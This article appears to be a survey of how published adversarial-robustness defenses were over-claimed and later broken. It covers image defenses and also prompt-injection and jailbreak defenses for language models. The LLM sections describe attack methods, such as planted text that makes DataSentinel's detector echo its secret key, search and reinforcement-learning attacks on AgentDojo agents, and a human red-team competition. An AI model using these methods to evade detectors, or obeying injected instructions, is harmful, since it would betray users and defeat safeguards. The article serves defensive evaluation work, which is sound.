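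Ensemble Everything Everywhere tested its defense with the version of AutoAttack meant for models with random components, a stronger test than many earlier papers used. But the CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, and the model classified 92 of them correctly. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 64 to 80 percent, too wide a range to support a claim of third place on the leaderboard. The CIFAR-100 result came from 512 images, and its lead of 5.5 points was about twice the reported margin of error.

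RobustBench would not have listed the defense anyway. Its rules, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, exclude models with any randomness because such defenses often only make gradient-based attacks harder.

The results table is also inconsistent on CIFAR-100, where the two attacks in the suite left 40.63 and 37.32 percent accuracy, but the headline figure is 48.16 percent. Together, the attacks should never leave more accuracy than the stronger one does alone. Fort and Lakshminarayanan probably fed the finished images back into the model with new random noise, and some that had fooled it once no longer did. That is a fair way to score a defense that uses randomness, since an attacker wants images that work reliably. The higher accuracy also suggests that many of the attack's successes depended on favorable random noise.

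Fort and Lakshminarayanan's most persuasive evidence was that when they attacked the model, the changes to the image often looked like the target class to a person. Attacks that follow a masked gradient usually produce meaningless noise. They suspected that models with this property of producing recognizable changes would also be robust. But an attack can follow the gradient toward a recognizable picture of a car and still miss a smaller change that causes the same error.

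Ensemble Everything Everywhere also considered gradient masking. In a test on ten separate networks at half the usual perturbation bound, CrossMax kept 22 percent accuracy, while versions that skipped or reordered its two subtractions kept 4 percent or less. The paper made a similar comparison on the multi-resolution model and concluded that CrossMax was "very likely not accidentally masking gradients". This is weak evidence, because a version that masked gradients would also score best.

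In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, an undated test on the code-sharing site GitHub, Jordan checked for masking more directly. He trained ten networks, combined them with CrossMax, and attacked the combination with PGD. Its accuracy under this attack was 77.8 percent. He then made adversarial images against the ordinary combination of the same networks and tested the CrossMax version on them. Its accuracy fell to 2.2 percent, about the same as the ordinary combination's 2.4 percent.

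This test covers CrossMax alone, without the noisy resolutions or the intermediate layers. The drop from 77.8 percent also makes the gap between claim and result look larger than it is, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used a stronger attack and, according to Jordan, reported only about 17 percent for such a combination.

### The November 2024 attack

On November 22, 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the full defense was not robust either. (Jie Zhang did not work on the feature scattering or GAIRAT papers.) Their attack reduced accuracy from 62 to 4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 1 percent on CIFAR-100, supposedly within the bound of 8/255.

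The starting point of 62 percent is lower than the 72 percent in the defense paper, which was for three models combined. The attackers worked from a demonstration notebook that Fort had made public, and Fort later described that version as much weaker than the full defense.

### How the perturbations grew

The attack ran PGD in several rounds, each starting from the previous round's output. This is a reasonable way to refine an adversarial example if every round measures the bound from the original image, but the attackers' code measured it from the image at the start of each round.

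If $x^{(0)}$ is the original and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after round $k$, the code enforced only the condition on the left:

$$\left\|x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)}\right\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\left\|x^{(k)}-x^{(0)}\right\|_\infty\leq k\varepsilon.$$

The double bars stand for the largest change to any pixel value. Each round could add another 8/255, so the total could reach $k$ times the bound. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and measured the growth:

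| Round | Intended limit | Limit the code allowed | Largest change Fort measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | 8/255 | within 8/255 |
| 2 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 15.8/255 |
| 3 | 8/255 | 24/255 | 23.6/255 |
| 4 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 30.5/255 |
| 20 | 8/255 | 160/255 | not given |

The mistake was easy to miss because it was in the loop that called the PGD function. The function itself correctly applied the bound to whatever image it received, so someone who checked only the function would have found nothing wrong.

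By round 16 the code allowed a change of 128/255, just over half the range of pixel values. As with Sabre, that is enough to turn any image solid gray, so no classifier can score above 10 percent on CIFAR-10 or 1 percent on CIFAR-100. An attack that used the full allowance would therefore have shown almost nothing about this defense. Many images may have needed fewer rounds, but readers could not tell which results were valid without knowing the size of each change.

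The attackers put the excess at 10 times the bound, and Fort put it at up to 20 times. Both can be right, since the default setting of 20 rounds allowed changes of up to 20 times the bound, while the example image in Fort's note has a change of 83/255, or 10.4 times the bound. The damage is easy to see in that image, so the attackers could have caught the error by looking at a few of their own results.

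### Fort's note and the corrected paper

Fort found the error because his own version of the attack, which tracked the size of the changes, didn't reproduce the published results. He then examined the attackers' code. On December 10, 18 days after the attack paper appeared, Jie Zhang confirmed the mistake by email. Two days later Tramèr acknowledged it on social media: "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that."

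In a note published on January 22, 2025, Fort argued that the defense kept "non-trivial" robustness when attacks respected the bound. He also gave a preliminary figure of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a larger network.

Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count. At a November 2024 lecture, he had shown the audience two attacked images and a short list of labels. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the model, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. If an attack changes what people see, the model has arguably made no mistake. But he had picked the two images and limited the answers, and he gave no estimate of how often this happens. The objection would also apply to the original 48 percent, which he and Lakshminarayanan had measured with the same bound and compared with other models' scores.

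The attackers replaced their preprint on February 4, 2025. A second team, which had commented on the defense on OpenReview in 2024, joined them as co-authors. The new version explains the bug and thanks Fort, and its title no longer declares the defense "Not Robust". The corrected attack gave these results:

| Dataset | Before the attack | November 2024, faulty | February 2025, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
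| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 4% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 1% | 14% |

The faulty paper had therefore exaggerated the break, but the defense was still much weaker than claimed. Mądry's 2017 model keeps 44 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, four times as much as this defense. The corrected paper also presents evidence that the original evaluation was too weak, since it passed a test with planted adversarial examples only 60 percent of the time.

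Fort, the defender, tested a different model, so his figure of more than 20 percent doesn't contradict the 14 percent. Even if his figure holds, it is less than half of the original claim and therefore supports the main conclusion of the corrected attack paper.

The corrected accuracy is higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which is a little surprising because CIFAR-100 gives an attacker many more wrong labels to aim for. Differences between the tested models could explain this, or a stronger attack on CIFAR-100 may be possible.

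### Checking the images separately

After the error, the attackers began saving their adversarial images and checking them with a separate script. The script would catch a bug like this one immediately, because it compares each altered image with the original photograph and doesn't rely on the attack's own record of the starting image.

The same check would not have caught the error in the 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning, because a separate script would have used the same incorrectly rebuilt model. For a randomized defense, the script also has to run the model several times with fresh noise, or it may count an attack that worked only by chance as a success.

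Carlini and colleagues used a similar separation in *AutoAdvExBench*, their March 2025 benchmark for AI agents that attack defenses. An agent submits a set of images, and the benchmark measures the defense's accuracy on them, regardless of how the agent made them. Carlini and colleagues warned that beating a defense in the benchmark does not prove it broken, because they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings for it.

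### Why this correction took weeks instead of years

The attackers admitted the error within three weeks of publication and published corrected results within eleven weeks. The error in the attack on stochastic activation pruning had lasted more than two and a half years.

Access to code did much to help each side check the other's work. Fort's public notebook gave the attackers his own implementation of the defense, so there was no need to argue about whether they had rebuilt it correctly, only about whether it was strong enough. Fort could read the attack code and point to the faulty lines. He called the attackers' repository "private", although his note gives its address, so it is unclear whether an outside reader could have found the bug.

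Personal contact also helped. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had thanked Carlini in their paper. When Fort found the problem, he wrote to the attackers, who agreed with him instead of defending their numbers. By contrast, Carlini had sent six emails about Sabre without getting the missing code.

The mistake was also unusually easy to prove. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), whose authors include three of the four original attackers, gives the limit of 8/255 as an example of a simple threat model. Fort settled the matter by showing an image with a change of 83/255. Disagreements over whether someone has rebuilt a defense faithfully, or over what an attacker may know, can go on much longer.

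The attack paper was a preprint, so its authors could replace it without asking a conference. The faulty figures still stayed in the current version for eight weeks after Zhang confirmed the error, and anyone who read only the preprint during that time would have had no warning.

The defense's original claims have been slower to change. The workshop's page for the poster has the 72 and 48 percent figures with no mention of the attack. In August 2025, HyperAI's web leaderboard *Adversarial Attack On Cifar 100* had only two entries, both from the defense paper, at 47.85 and 51.28 percent. Those are the figures for the versions with adversarial training.

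## Defenses for language models published in 2024 and 2025

Fort settled the dispute over Ensemble Everything Everywhere by measuring how much an attack had changed an image. Attacks on language models use text, and researchers have not agreed on a comparable measure for it.

Most of these defenses target jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read. For example, if someone asks an AI assistant to summarize their inbox, one of the emails may contain an instruction to forward bank statements to a stranger. Papers on jailbreak defenses claim that the model will still refuse, while papers on prompt-injection defenses claim that the model will ignore the planted instructions or that a detector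 will flag them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported breaking twelve language model defenses, most with attack success rates above 90 percent. Most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. The fourteen researchers included Carlini and Tramèr, who had re-tested thirteen image and speech defenses in 2020.

### Why these claims are harder to review

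An attacker who plants text in an email can usually write anything, at any length, so language-model defenses have no agreed perturbation bound. This leaves reviewers without a simple test for impossible results, such as the one for image classifiers, which can't beat random guessing if an attacker is allowed to turn every image the same gray.

It can be unclear what counts as an attack. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompt injection can become ordinary disinformation when the attacker's aim matches the user's request. For example, a user might ask which hotel a web page recommends after an attacker has added a false recommendation to the page. The model gives the attacker's answer by doing what the user asked, and the page contains no injected instruction for a detector to find.

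Scoring attacks on language models is also less certain than scoring attacks on image classifiers, because a test photograph has a known label, while whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgment. Researchers often leave that judgment to another model, which an attack can also fool. When Nasr's team attacked a defense called StruQ, their program learned to repeat a string many times, which earned a high score but was not evidence that the defense had failed. The team checked their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

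A defense's scores can be accurate even when the test is too narrow. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) criticized several papers for relying mainly on one planted instruction, which told the model to print "Hacked!". They also objected to papers that reported only AUC, a measure of how well a detector ranks contaminated inputs above clean ones. A detector with a high AUC can still make many errors at the cutoff its operator chooses.

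Automatic attacks are also less reliable on text than on images. PGD can change pixel values gradually, but replacing one word can alter a model's reply unpredictably. GCG, a widely used gradient attack on language models, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Nasr and colleagues, skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. A reviewer who asks for a stronger attack may therefore be asking for work by human experts, not just a longer run of a standard program.

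Many authors have tested their defenses against fixed collections of old attacks. Geng and colleagues compared their evaluation platform with eight earlier benchmarks and classed the attacks in all eight as static, meaning they don't adapt to the defense.

### The twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that work in different ways:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a protective prompt that its designers found by optimization.
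- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate programs that flag suspicious text.
- **Secret knowledge.** DataSentinel and MELON rely on information that the attacker supposedly lacks.

For each defense, the attackers picked the method they thought most likely to work. One method was reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model proposes a text, sees the reply and a score, and learns from them. It succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and 100 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

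"The Attacker Moves Second" tested defenses for AI agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, travel bookings and workplace chat. It used a search program in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks. The Meta SecAlign paper had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on this benchmark, but the search achieved 96 percent.

The table gives the results for the other seven AgentDojo defenses on two of the models. The "fixed attack" is a template that comes with the benchmark.

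| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
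| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the fixed attack on Gemini, so a reader could have doubted these defenses before anyone designed a better attack. In their main text, Nasr and colleagues mention fixed-attack success rates "as low as 1%" for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Their detailed results give 1 percent only for Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the attack succeeded against that model 5 percent of the time.

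The attackers also overstated one conclusion. They wrote that prompting defenses were no more robust than an undefended model, but on GPT-5 Mini their search succeeded 47 percent of the time with Spotlighting and 75 percent without it. With 80 test cases, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this gap, although they noted that search results vary a lot from run to run. They expected a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini as well, but reported no test of this.

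PIGuard held up best against the search on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39 percent of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74 percent without it. Washington University in St. Louis announced in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* that PIGuard had come first among the models in a large test by Mozilla AI. Mozilla AI's chief executive praised its results on parts of BIPIA, a benchmark with static attacks. PIGuard may well be the best available filter on such a test and still fail against most adaptive attacks.

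The twelve re-tested defenses are not a random sample of published defenses. Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" systems, in which the agent settles on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks were certain to fail against these systems in most of the selected scenarios. Such systems can handle fewer kinds of task, but because Nasr and colleagues left them out, the re-test doesn't show that every approach fails.

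### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues report that entrants beat every challenge in an online competition that drew more than 500 people and offered $20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote text to plant in AgentDojo, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again.

People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. As a group, people succeeded in all 29, and the program succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them might attempt a scenario that the program attempted once. Three entrants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

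The rates per submission are much lower. On the one pair of tasks tested, MELON reduced the share of attack submissions that succeeded from 11.1 percent to 0.4 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. It didn't help on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, where the rate was 1.9 percent without MELON and 2.4 percent with it.

On five of six models, entrants succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter than without it. The filter probably didn't help them. Different people may have attempted the two versions, or the same people may have improved with practice.

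Some of the competition's figures are hard to reconcile. The success rate was 0.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, and for GPT-5 with Protect AI's detector. If people beat every challenge, each of these rates must have been rounded down from at least one success among more than 2,000 submissions, which is possible. The description of the competition mentions five defenses, while a summary of the experiments lists human testing for eight, so by either count people did not test all twelve.

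### Defenses that had passed peer review

At least five of the twelve defenses had appeared at selective conferences:

| Defense | Conference |
|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | NeurIPS 2024 |
| MELON | ICML 2025 |
| PIGuard | ACL 2025, a language-processing conference |
| StruQ | USENIX Security 2025 |
| DataSentinel | IEEE S&P 2025 |

The re-test by Nasr and colleagues cites the other seven as preprints, web pages, or software and its documentation, though some may also have appeared at conferences. USENIX Security has since accepted the re-test as well.

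*StruQ* is a good test of whether expertise would have been enough to catch flawed defenses. The paper (Chen, Piet et al., 2025) claimed to significantly improve resistance to prompt injection "with little or no impact on utility". David Wagner, one of its four authors, had helped break the ICLR 2018 defenses and, before that, ten detectors of adversarial examples. Few reviewers could have had more experience with attacks.

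Another StruQ author, Chawin Sitawarin, later co-wrote the re-test that broke it. Sander Schulhoff, who had published a guide to Prompt Sandwiching, was also on the attacking team. Their participation makes it less likely that the team misunderstood the basics of how these defenses work, though it doesn't prove that the attacks were fair to them.

StruQ's abstract claims only an improvement, not immunity, so the defense could still help against weaker attackers. Jia and colleagues had challenged even that claim in May 2025, a few months before StruQ was presented at USENIX Security. They reported that StruQ was vulnerable to existing attacks and substantially reduced the model's general usefulness. The original evaluation had compared the quality of the model's answers with those of a reference model. Jia and colleagues objected that a model can get the same score on this measure with and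 without the defense, even if it performs poorly in both cases.

### DataSentinel's secret key

S&P's reviews of *DataSentinel* are not public, so the paper itself is the best guide to what the reviewers saw. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presented a detector trained specifically against attacks that try to evade it, and claimed that the detector caught both existing and adaptive attacks.

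The detector is a language model that reads untrusted text before the application's main model does. The defense asks it to repeat a random key, such as seven letters, and ignore the text that follows. If the detector returns the key, the defense treats the text as clean. Otherwise, it assumes that instructions in the text distracted the detector, and rejects the text. Liu and colleagues trained the detector to be easy to distract, so that it would fail to return the key when the text contained planted instructions.

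In July 2025, two months after the conference, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this design lets an attacker evade detection. An attacker can't guess the key, but the key is in the same prompt as the attacker's text. That text can therefore make the detector return the key, without the attacker learning it, and make the main model do something else.

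Let $p$ be the chance that the detector obeys the defender's request despite the planted text, and $q$ the chance that it obeys the planted text. The chance of missing an attack is then

$$P(\text{miss})=\begin{cases}p & \text{for an ordinary attack}\\ p+q & \text{for an attack that makes the detector return the key.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose training lowers $p$ from 30 to 1 percent and raises $q$ from 70 to 99 percent. The detector then misses 1 percent of ordinary attacks instead of 30 percent, but an attack that makes it return the key still gets through every time.

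Choudhary and colleagues tested this explanation with 500 random keys. Their planted text told the detector to return the key and then a marker word that the defender's request didn't mention. The detector returned both 94.8 percent of the time, so it was evidently following the planted text.

They then tested complete attacks with seven kinds of planted task, such as spam detection and grammar correction. DataSentinel caught 13 percent of the attacks on average. Its detection rate ranged from 1.3 percent when the planted task was identifying hate speech to 53.5 percent when it was summarizing text, the task Liu and colleagues had used to train the detector. With GPT-4.1 as the main model, the average score on the planted tasks was 54 percent without DataSentinel and 49 percent with it.

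### Two unfair comparisons in the DataSentinel attack paper

Choudhary and colleagues concluded that DataSentinel's training had not made the detector more robust, because the untrained version missed far fewer of their attacks. The averages over the seven tasks show why this comparison is misleading:

| | Untrained detector | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs wrongly rejected | 88% | 0.1% |
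| Ordinary attacks missed | 2.3% | 0% |
| New attacks missed | 8.1% | 86.7% |

DataSentinel's untrained detector rejected almost everything. A program that rejected 88 percent of inputs at random would miss 12 percent of attacks, only a little more than the 8.1 percent in the table. AmI had the same problem with the setting Ma and Ye recommended. Training made DataSentinel's detector usable and effective against ordinary attacks, but it also left the detector vulnerable to the new attack.

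They also described DataSentinel's 53.5 percent detection rate for summaries as hardly better than chance. But DataSentinel rejected no clean inputs in that test, while guessing would have rejected about half of them. It therefore did much better than chance, though not well enough for a security tool.

Neither mistake makes the original claim true, and other attackers reached the same conclusion using different methods. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make the main model switch between judging sentiment and detecting spam. Their attack, which subtly redefined the task, evaded DataSentinel every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as without a defense. The attack scored poorly at first and improved suddenly partway through training, so an evaluator with a small budget might have stopped too soon and reported that the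 defense worked. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, AI coding assistants also found attacks on DataSentinel.

The DataSentinel paper already included several adaptive attacks, so a request for one would not have kept it out of the conference. Choudhary and colleagues based the structure of their attack on one kind that Liu's team had tested. The detector had resisted the earlier versions, but an attacker can express the same idea in countless ways, and training on some of them doesn't guarantee protection against the rest.

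### Did the attackers know or spend too much?

Choudhary and colleagues took the main assumptions of their re-test from earlier work, including the DataSentinel paper, so it avoids an objection defenders can make to re-tests, that the attacker knew more than their threat model allows. The attacker knows how the defender words the request but not the key, and controls all of the untrusted text. The researchers didn't need access to the internals of either model. Their experiments don't cover an attacker who controls only one email among many, which might be more realistic.

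The objection is stronger against the reinforcement-learning attack on DataSentinel, because that attack's score used the probability that the detector assigned to the key. An outsider who saw only whether the defense accepted a text would not know that probability. But the simpler attack by Choudhary's team didn't need it.

Nasr and colleagues directly tested how much secrecy protects MELON. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, their search for attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of the defense and 95 percent with full knowledge, so keeping the method secret would have stopped only some of the attacks.

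Defenders can also object that the attacker was given too much computing power. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and said they were not measuring how hard each defense was to break. Their search results nevertheless suggest that the computing power an attack requires offers little protection. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success. With the seven defenses in the table, the median ranged from 14 to 46. These medians exclude cases in which the search found nothing after 800 queries, so they somewhat understate the number of queries needed, but on Gemini most of the defenses had few such cases.

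The reinforcement-learning attacks are harder to justify as realistic. They used a closed model with no safety training, which most attackers can't get, and ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. But attacks can work with far fewer resources. Geng and colleagues got past many defenses, without access to their internals, using attacks written by Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download.

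A stronger objection is that the search program received the agent's output after each attempt and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score, while someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger usually sees neither. The attacker could practice on their own copy of a public filter such as PIGuard, but the victim may use a different main model or different instructions. The re-test shows that these defenses fail against an attacker who can practice on the same system, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would work on the first try against an unfamiliar one.

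### What DataSentinel's authors wrote later

In May 2025, the month of the S&P conference, DataSentinel's five authors and one other researcher published the critique by Jia and colleagues. They argued that other teams had tested too few attacks and largely ignored adaptive ones. In the introduction, they name StruQ, PromptGuard and several other defenses as less successful than reported. They also describe DataSentinel's method there, but don't include it among those defenses.

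By April 2026, Jinyuan Jia, one of the five researchers who wrote the DataSentinel paper, had publicly taken a different view. Jia co-wrote the PIArena paper by Geng and colleagues, which lists DataSentinel, StruQ, MELON and PIGuard among defenses that looked effective at first but "were later shown to have limited effectiveness" in other tests. This clear acknowledgment does not appear in the DataSentinel paper.

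Geng and colleagues also re-tested eight defenses, including DataSentinel, PromptGuard and PIGuard, with their default settings. The defenses that did well on some tasks often failed on others.

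## Broken defenses that kept being cited and used as baselines

One of DataSentinel's authors later co-wrote a paper that lists DataSentinel among defenses of limited effectiveness. Other broken defenses have reappeared in new papers without such a warning. In February 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke ME-Net, a 2019 image defense. Four years later, Diallo and Patras compared Sabre with ME-Net and did not mention the break, although they knew about it, according to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

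### How ME-Net failed

ME-Net treats an image as a grid of numbers, sets each number to zero with probability $p$, and estimates the missing values from the remaining ones with a technique called matrix estimation. Photographs are regular enough for this to roughly restore them, but the process should destroy the pattern in an attacker's carefully chosen changes. The classifier trains on many reconstructions of each image, and in use it sees only one, made with a new random mask. *ME-Net* (2019) claimed that the method "consistently improves the state-of-the-art robustness" on several datasets.

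The original evaluation was fairly thorough. It used PGD with BPDA, two custom attacks and several gradient-free attacks. But the custom attacks did worse than BPDA, which suggests they were poor choices, and the gradient-free attacks it included work poorly against randomness. The evaluation also relied on restarting PGD from several random points, which doesn't help much here because every step still follows the gradient for one random mask, and the next mask may require a different step.

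Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step, which shrinks the random part of the error about sixfold (the square root of 40). On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation bound of 8/255, accuracy fell as follows.

| Attack | ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with BPDA, one mask per step | 35% | 50% |
| PGD with BPDA, average of 40 masks per step | 15% | 32% |

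The same network keeps more than 40 percent accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made a working defense worse, as thermometer encoding had done. The reason was probably the same, that the model had trained against an attack that was too weak.

The idea behind ME-Net had some merit. When the attackers removed the masking step and attacked the classifier by itself, they could not get its accuracy below 10 percent, even though it had never trained on adversarial examples. They concluded that training on damaged and repaired images may teach a network somewhat more robust features. The repair itself seems to have mattered less, since in the version they studied most closely, it left the masked CIFAR-10 image roughly unchanged.

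### How a broken baseline misleads

Researchers compare a new defense with older ones, called baselines, to show that it is an improvement. Suppose someone proposes a defense that combines another random cleaning step with adversarial training, and measures 55 percent accuracy using PGD with BPDA and one random draw per step. The new defense in this table is invented, and the other figures are those given above.

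| Defense | One random draw per step | Average of many draws |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | just over 40% | just over 40% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| New defense | 55% | not tested |

A reader who sees only the middle column will think that cleaning images helps and that the new method does it best. The right-hand column reverses the order of the first two defenses and leaves the third unknown. (Averaging makes no difference to adversarial training, which has no random step.)

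Replacing ME-Net's 50 percent with 32 percent would widen the new defense's lead from 5 points to 23 without fixing the comparison. The more useful lesson from the break is that the attack in the middle column can overstate robustness by 18 points for this kind of defense. To find out whether their own result is also overstated, the researchers would have to run the stronger attack on their own method.

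Sabre, like ME-Net, cleans an image before classifying it, so the attack that broke ME-Net was an obvious one to adapt. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Diallo and Patras did not try it. Their baseline for adversarial training, the one older method that had survived repeated attacks, was also wrong, so the Sabre paper had no sound comparison with it.

Authors may have good reasons to include a broken defense as a baseline. Readers often want to know how a new method compares with the most similar earlier one, and reviewers may ask for the comparison. But the authors should then report the older method's accuracy under the best known attack and try that attack on the new one.

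Surveys can also spread old claims. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, a survey from July 2020, describes ME-Net and attributes the claimed benefit to its designers, but doesn't mention that the defense had been broken five months earlier. This is a small lapse, since surveys take months to write and the wording is cautious. Sabre's lapse is more serious because it came four years after the break.

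### Defensive distillation and the meaning of a citation

Many citations of a claim come from people refuting it, so a citation count doesn't measure how many people still believe the claim. Defensive distillation, one of the earliest well-known defenses, is a good example.

The method changes how a network turns its scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, the probability is

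$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then uses the second network with $T$ set back to 1.

This last change hides the gradient. Suppose there are only two labels and the correct one scores 500 higher. At a temperature of 100, its probability is $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 99.3 percent. At a temperature of 1, the wrong label's probability is about $e^{-500}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the computed loss and its gradient are both exactly zero. An attacker can restore a usable gradient by dividing the scores by 100 before computing the loss, which doesn't change which label comes first. Hitaj's team rescaled GAIRAT's scores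 in a similar way in 2021. An attacker can also use a loss that compares the scores directly, without converting them to probabilities.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent, then showed that it did little against new ones. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the three new attacks worked about as well on distilled networks as on others.

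Both texts repeat the original claim to explain why it failed. A citation index would count the first as a citation of the distillation paper, just as it would count a paper that recommends the defense. *ME-Net* cites thermometer encoding and the input transformations more than a year after Athalye's team broke them, and its reference list doesn't show whether it cites them as good ideas or as warnings.

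How a paper uses a broken defense's result is better evidence of whether it accepts the original claim than the citation alone. A paper repeats the claim when it quotes the old accuracy as if it still held, either as a baseline or to support an argument. Giving the accuracy under the later attack corrects the claim. Many citations do neither, because the author only wants to acknowledge an earlier idea.

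### A patent on discretizing inputs

The United States also granted Google a patent on thermometer encoding on June 7, 2022, more than four years after an attack broke the defense, which happened before the conference where it was presented. The patent, *Increasing Security of Neural Networks by Discretizing Neural Network Inputs* (Roy, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2022), describes a layer that replaces each number in an input with a row of ones and zeros.

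The patent puts the ones at the end of each thermometer code, whereas Athalye's team wrote them at the start:

| Value | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0100000000 | 0111111111 |
| 0.66 | 0000001000 | 0000001111 |
| 0.92 | 0000000001 | 0000000001 |

In a one-hot code, only one digit is 1, so any two different codes differ in exactly two places. The thermometer codes for 0.13 and 0.66 differ in five places, and those for 0.13 and 0.92 differ in eight. The inventors argued that the encoding should not hurt ordinary accuracy because the network can still tell which values are close together.

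They also wrote that a network with this layer "becomes less susceptible to adversarial attacks". One reason they gave was that the layer applies a "non-differentiable and strongly non-linear transformation". Athalye's team had shown that this property made the original tests give misleading results without protecting the network.

The patent's list of references includes the thermometer encoding paper but not the attack paper. This omission is easier to excuse because Google filed a provisional application on October 27, 2017, three months before the attack. It is harder to excuse because Google filed the international application on October 29, 2018, nine months after the attack and seven months after Ian Goodfellow, one of the inventors, had acknowledged in print that Athalye's team broke several defenses. The US application of April 2020 was a continuation of the international one.

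Patent examiners mainly look for earlier work that would make an invention old or obvious. A paper from February 2018 was too late to count as earlier work for an idea in a 2017 filing, so the examiner had little reason to cite it. Examiners also don't attack a network to see whether it is robust. The patent gives Google legal rights over a method but is not evidence that the method works. A reader who doesn't know this could easily mistake a granted patent with "Increasing Security" in its title for an independent endorsement.

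### DEEPSEC's ranking of defenses

A platform that tests many defenses in the same way could correct this kind of record by showing which old claims hold up. DEEPSEC, which Ling and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, attempted this with 16 attacks and 13 defenses. DEEPSEC concluded that all the leading defenses were "more or less" effective, a year after Athalye's team had broken several of them. LID, one of the detectors that team had evaded, had the highest average detection rate in DEEPSEC's tests.

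In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) argued that DEEPSEC's results were seriously misleading. His main objection was that DEEPSEC generated adversarial images on an undefended network and then tested every defended network on those same images. Such an attack can fail because the defense has changed the network slightly, even if new adversarial images would be easy to find for the defended network.

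DEEPSEC also averaged the results of different attacks. Suppose one defense keeps 100 percent accuracy under nine attacks and 0 percent under a tenth, while another keeps 45 percent under all ten. The first has the higher average, 90 percent, but an attacker who can choose will use the tenth attack, so the first defense's robust accuracy is zero.

Several of the attacks were weaker than they should have been:

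| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Carlini's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one gradient step | 30.4% | 66%, with his own code on DEEPSEC's network |
| JSMA, which changes few pixels | 76% | 95%, with code from CleverHans, a public library of attacks |
| BIM, several gradient steps | 75.6% | 100%, in earlier research |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, in earlier research |

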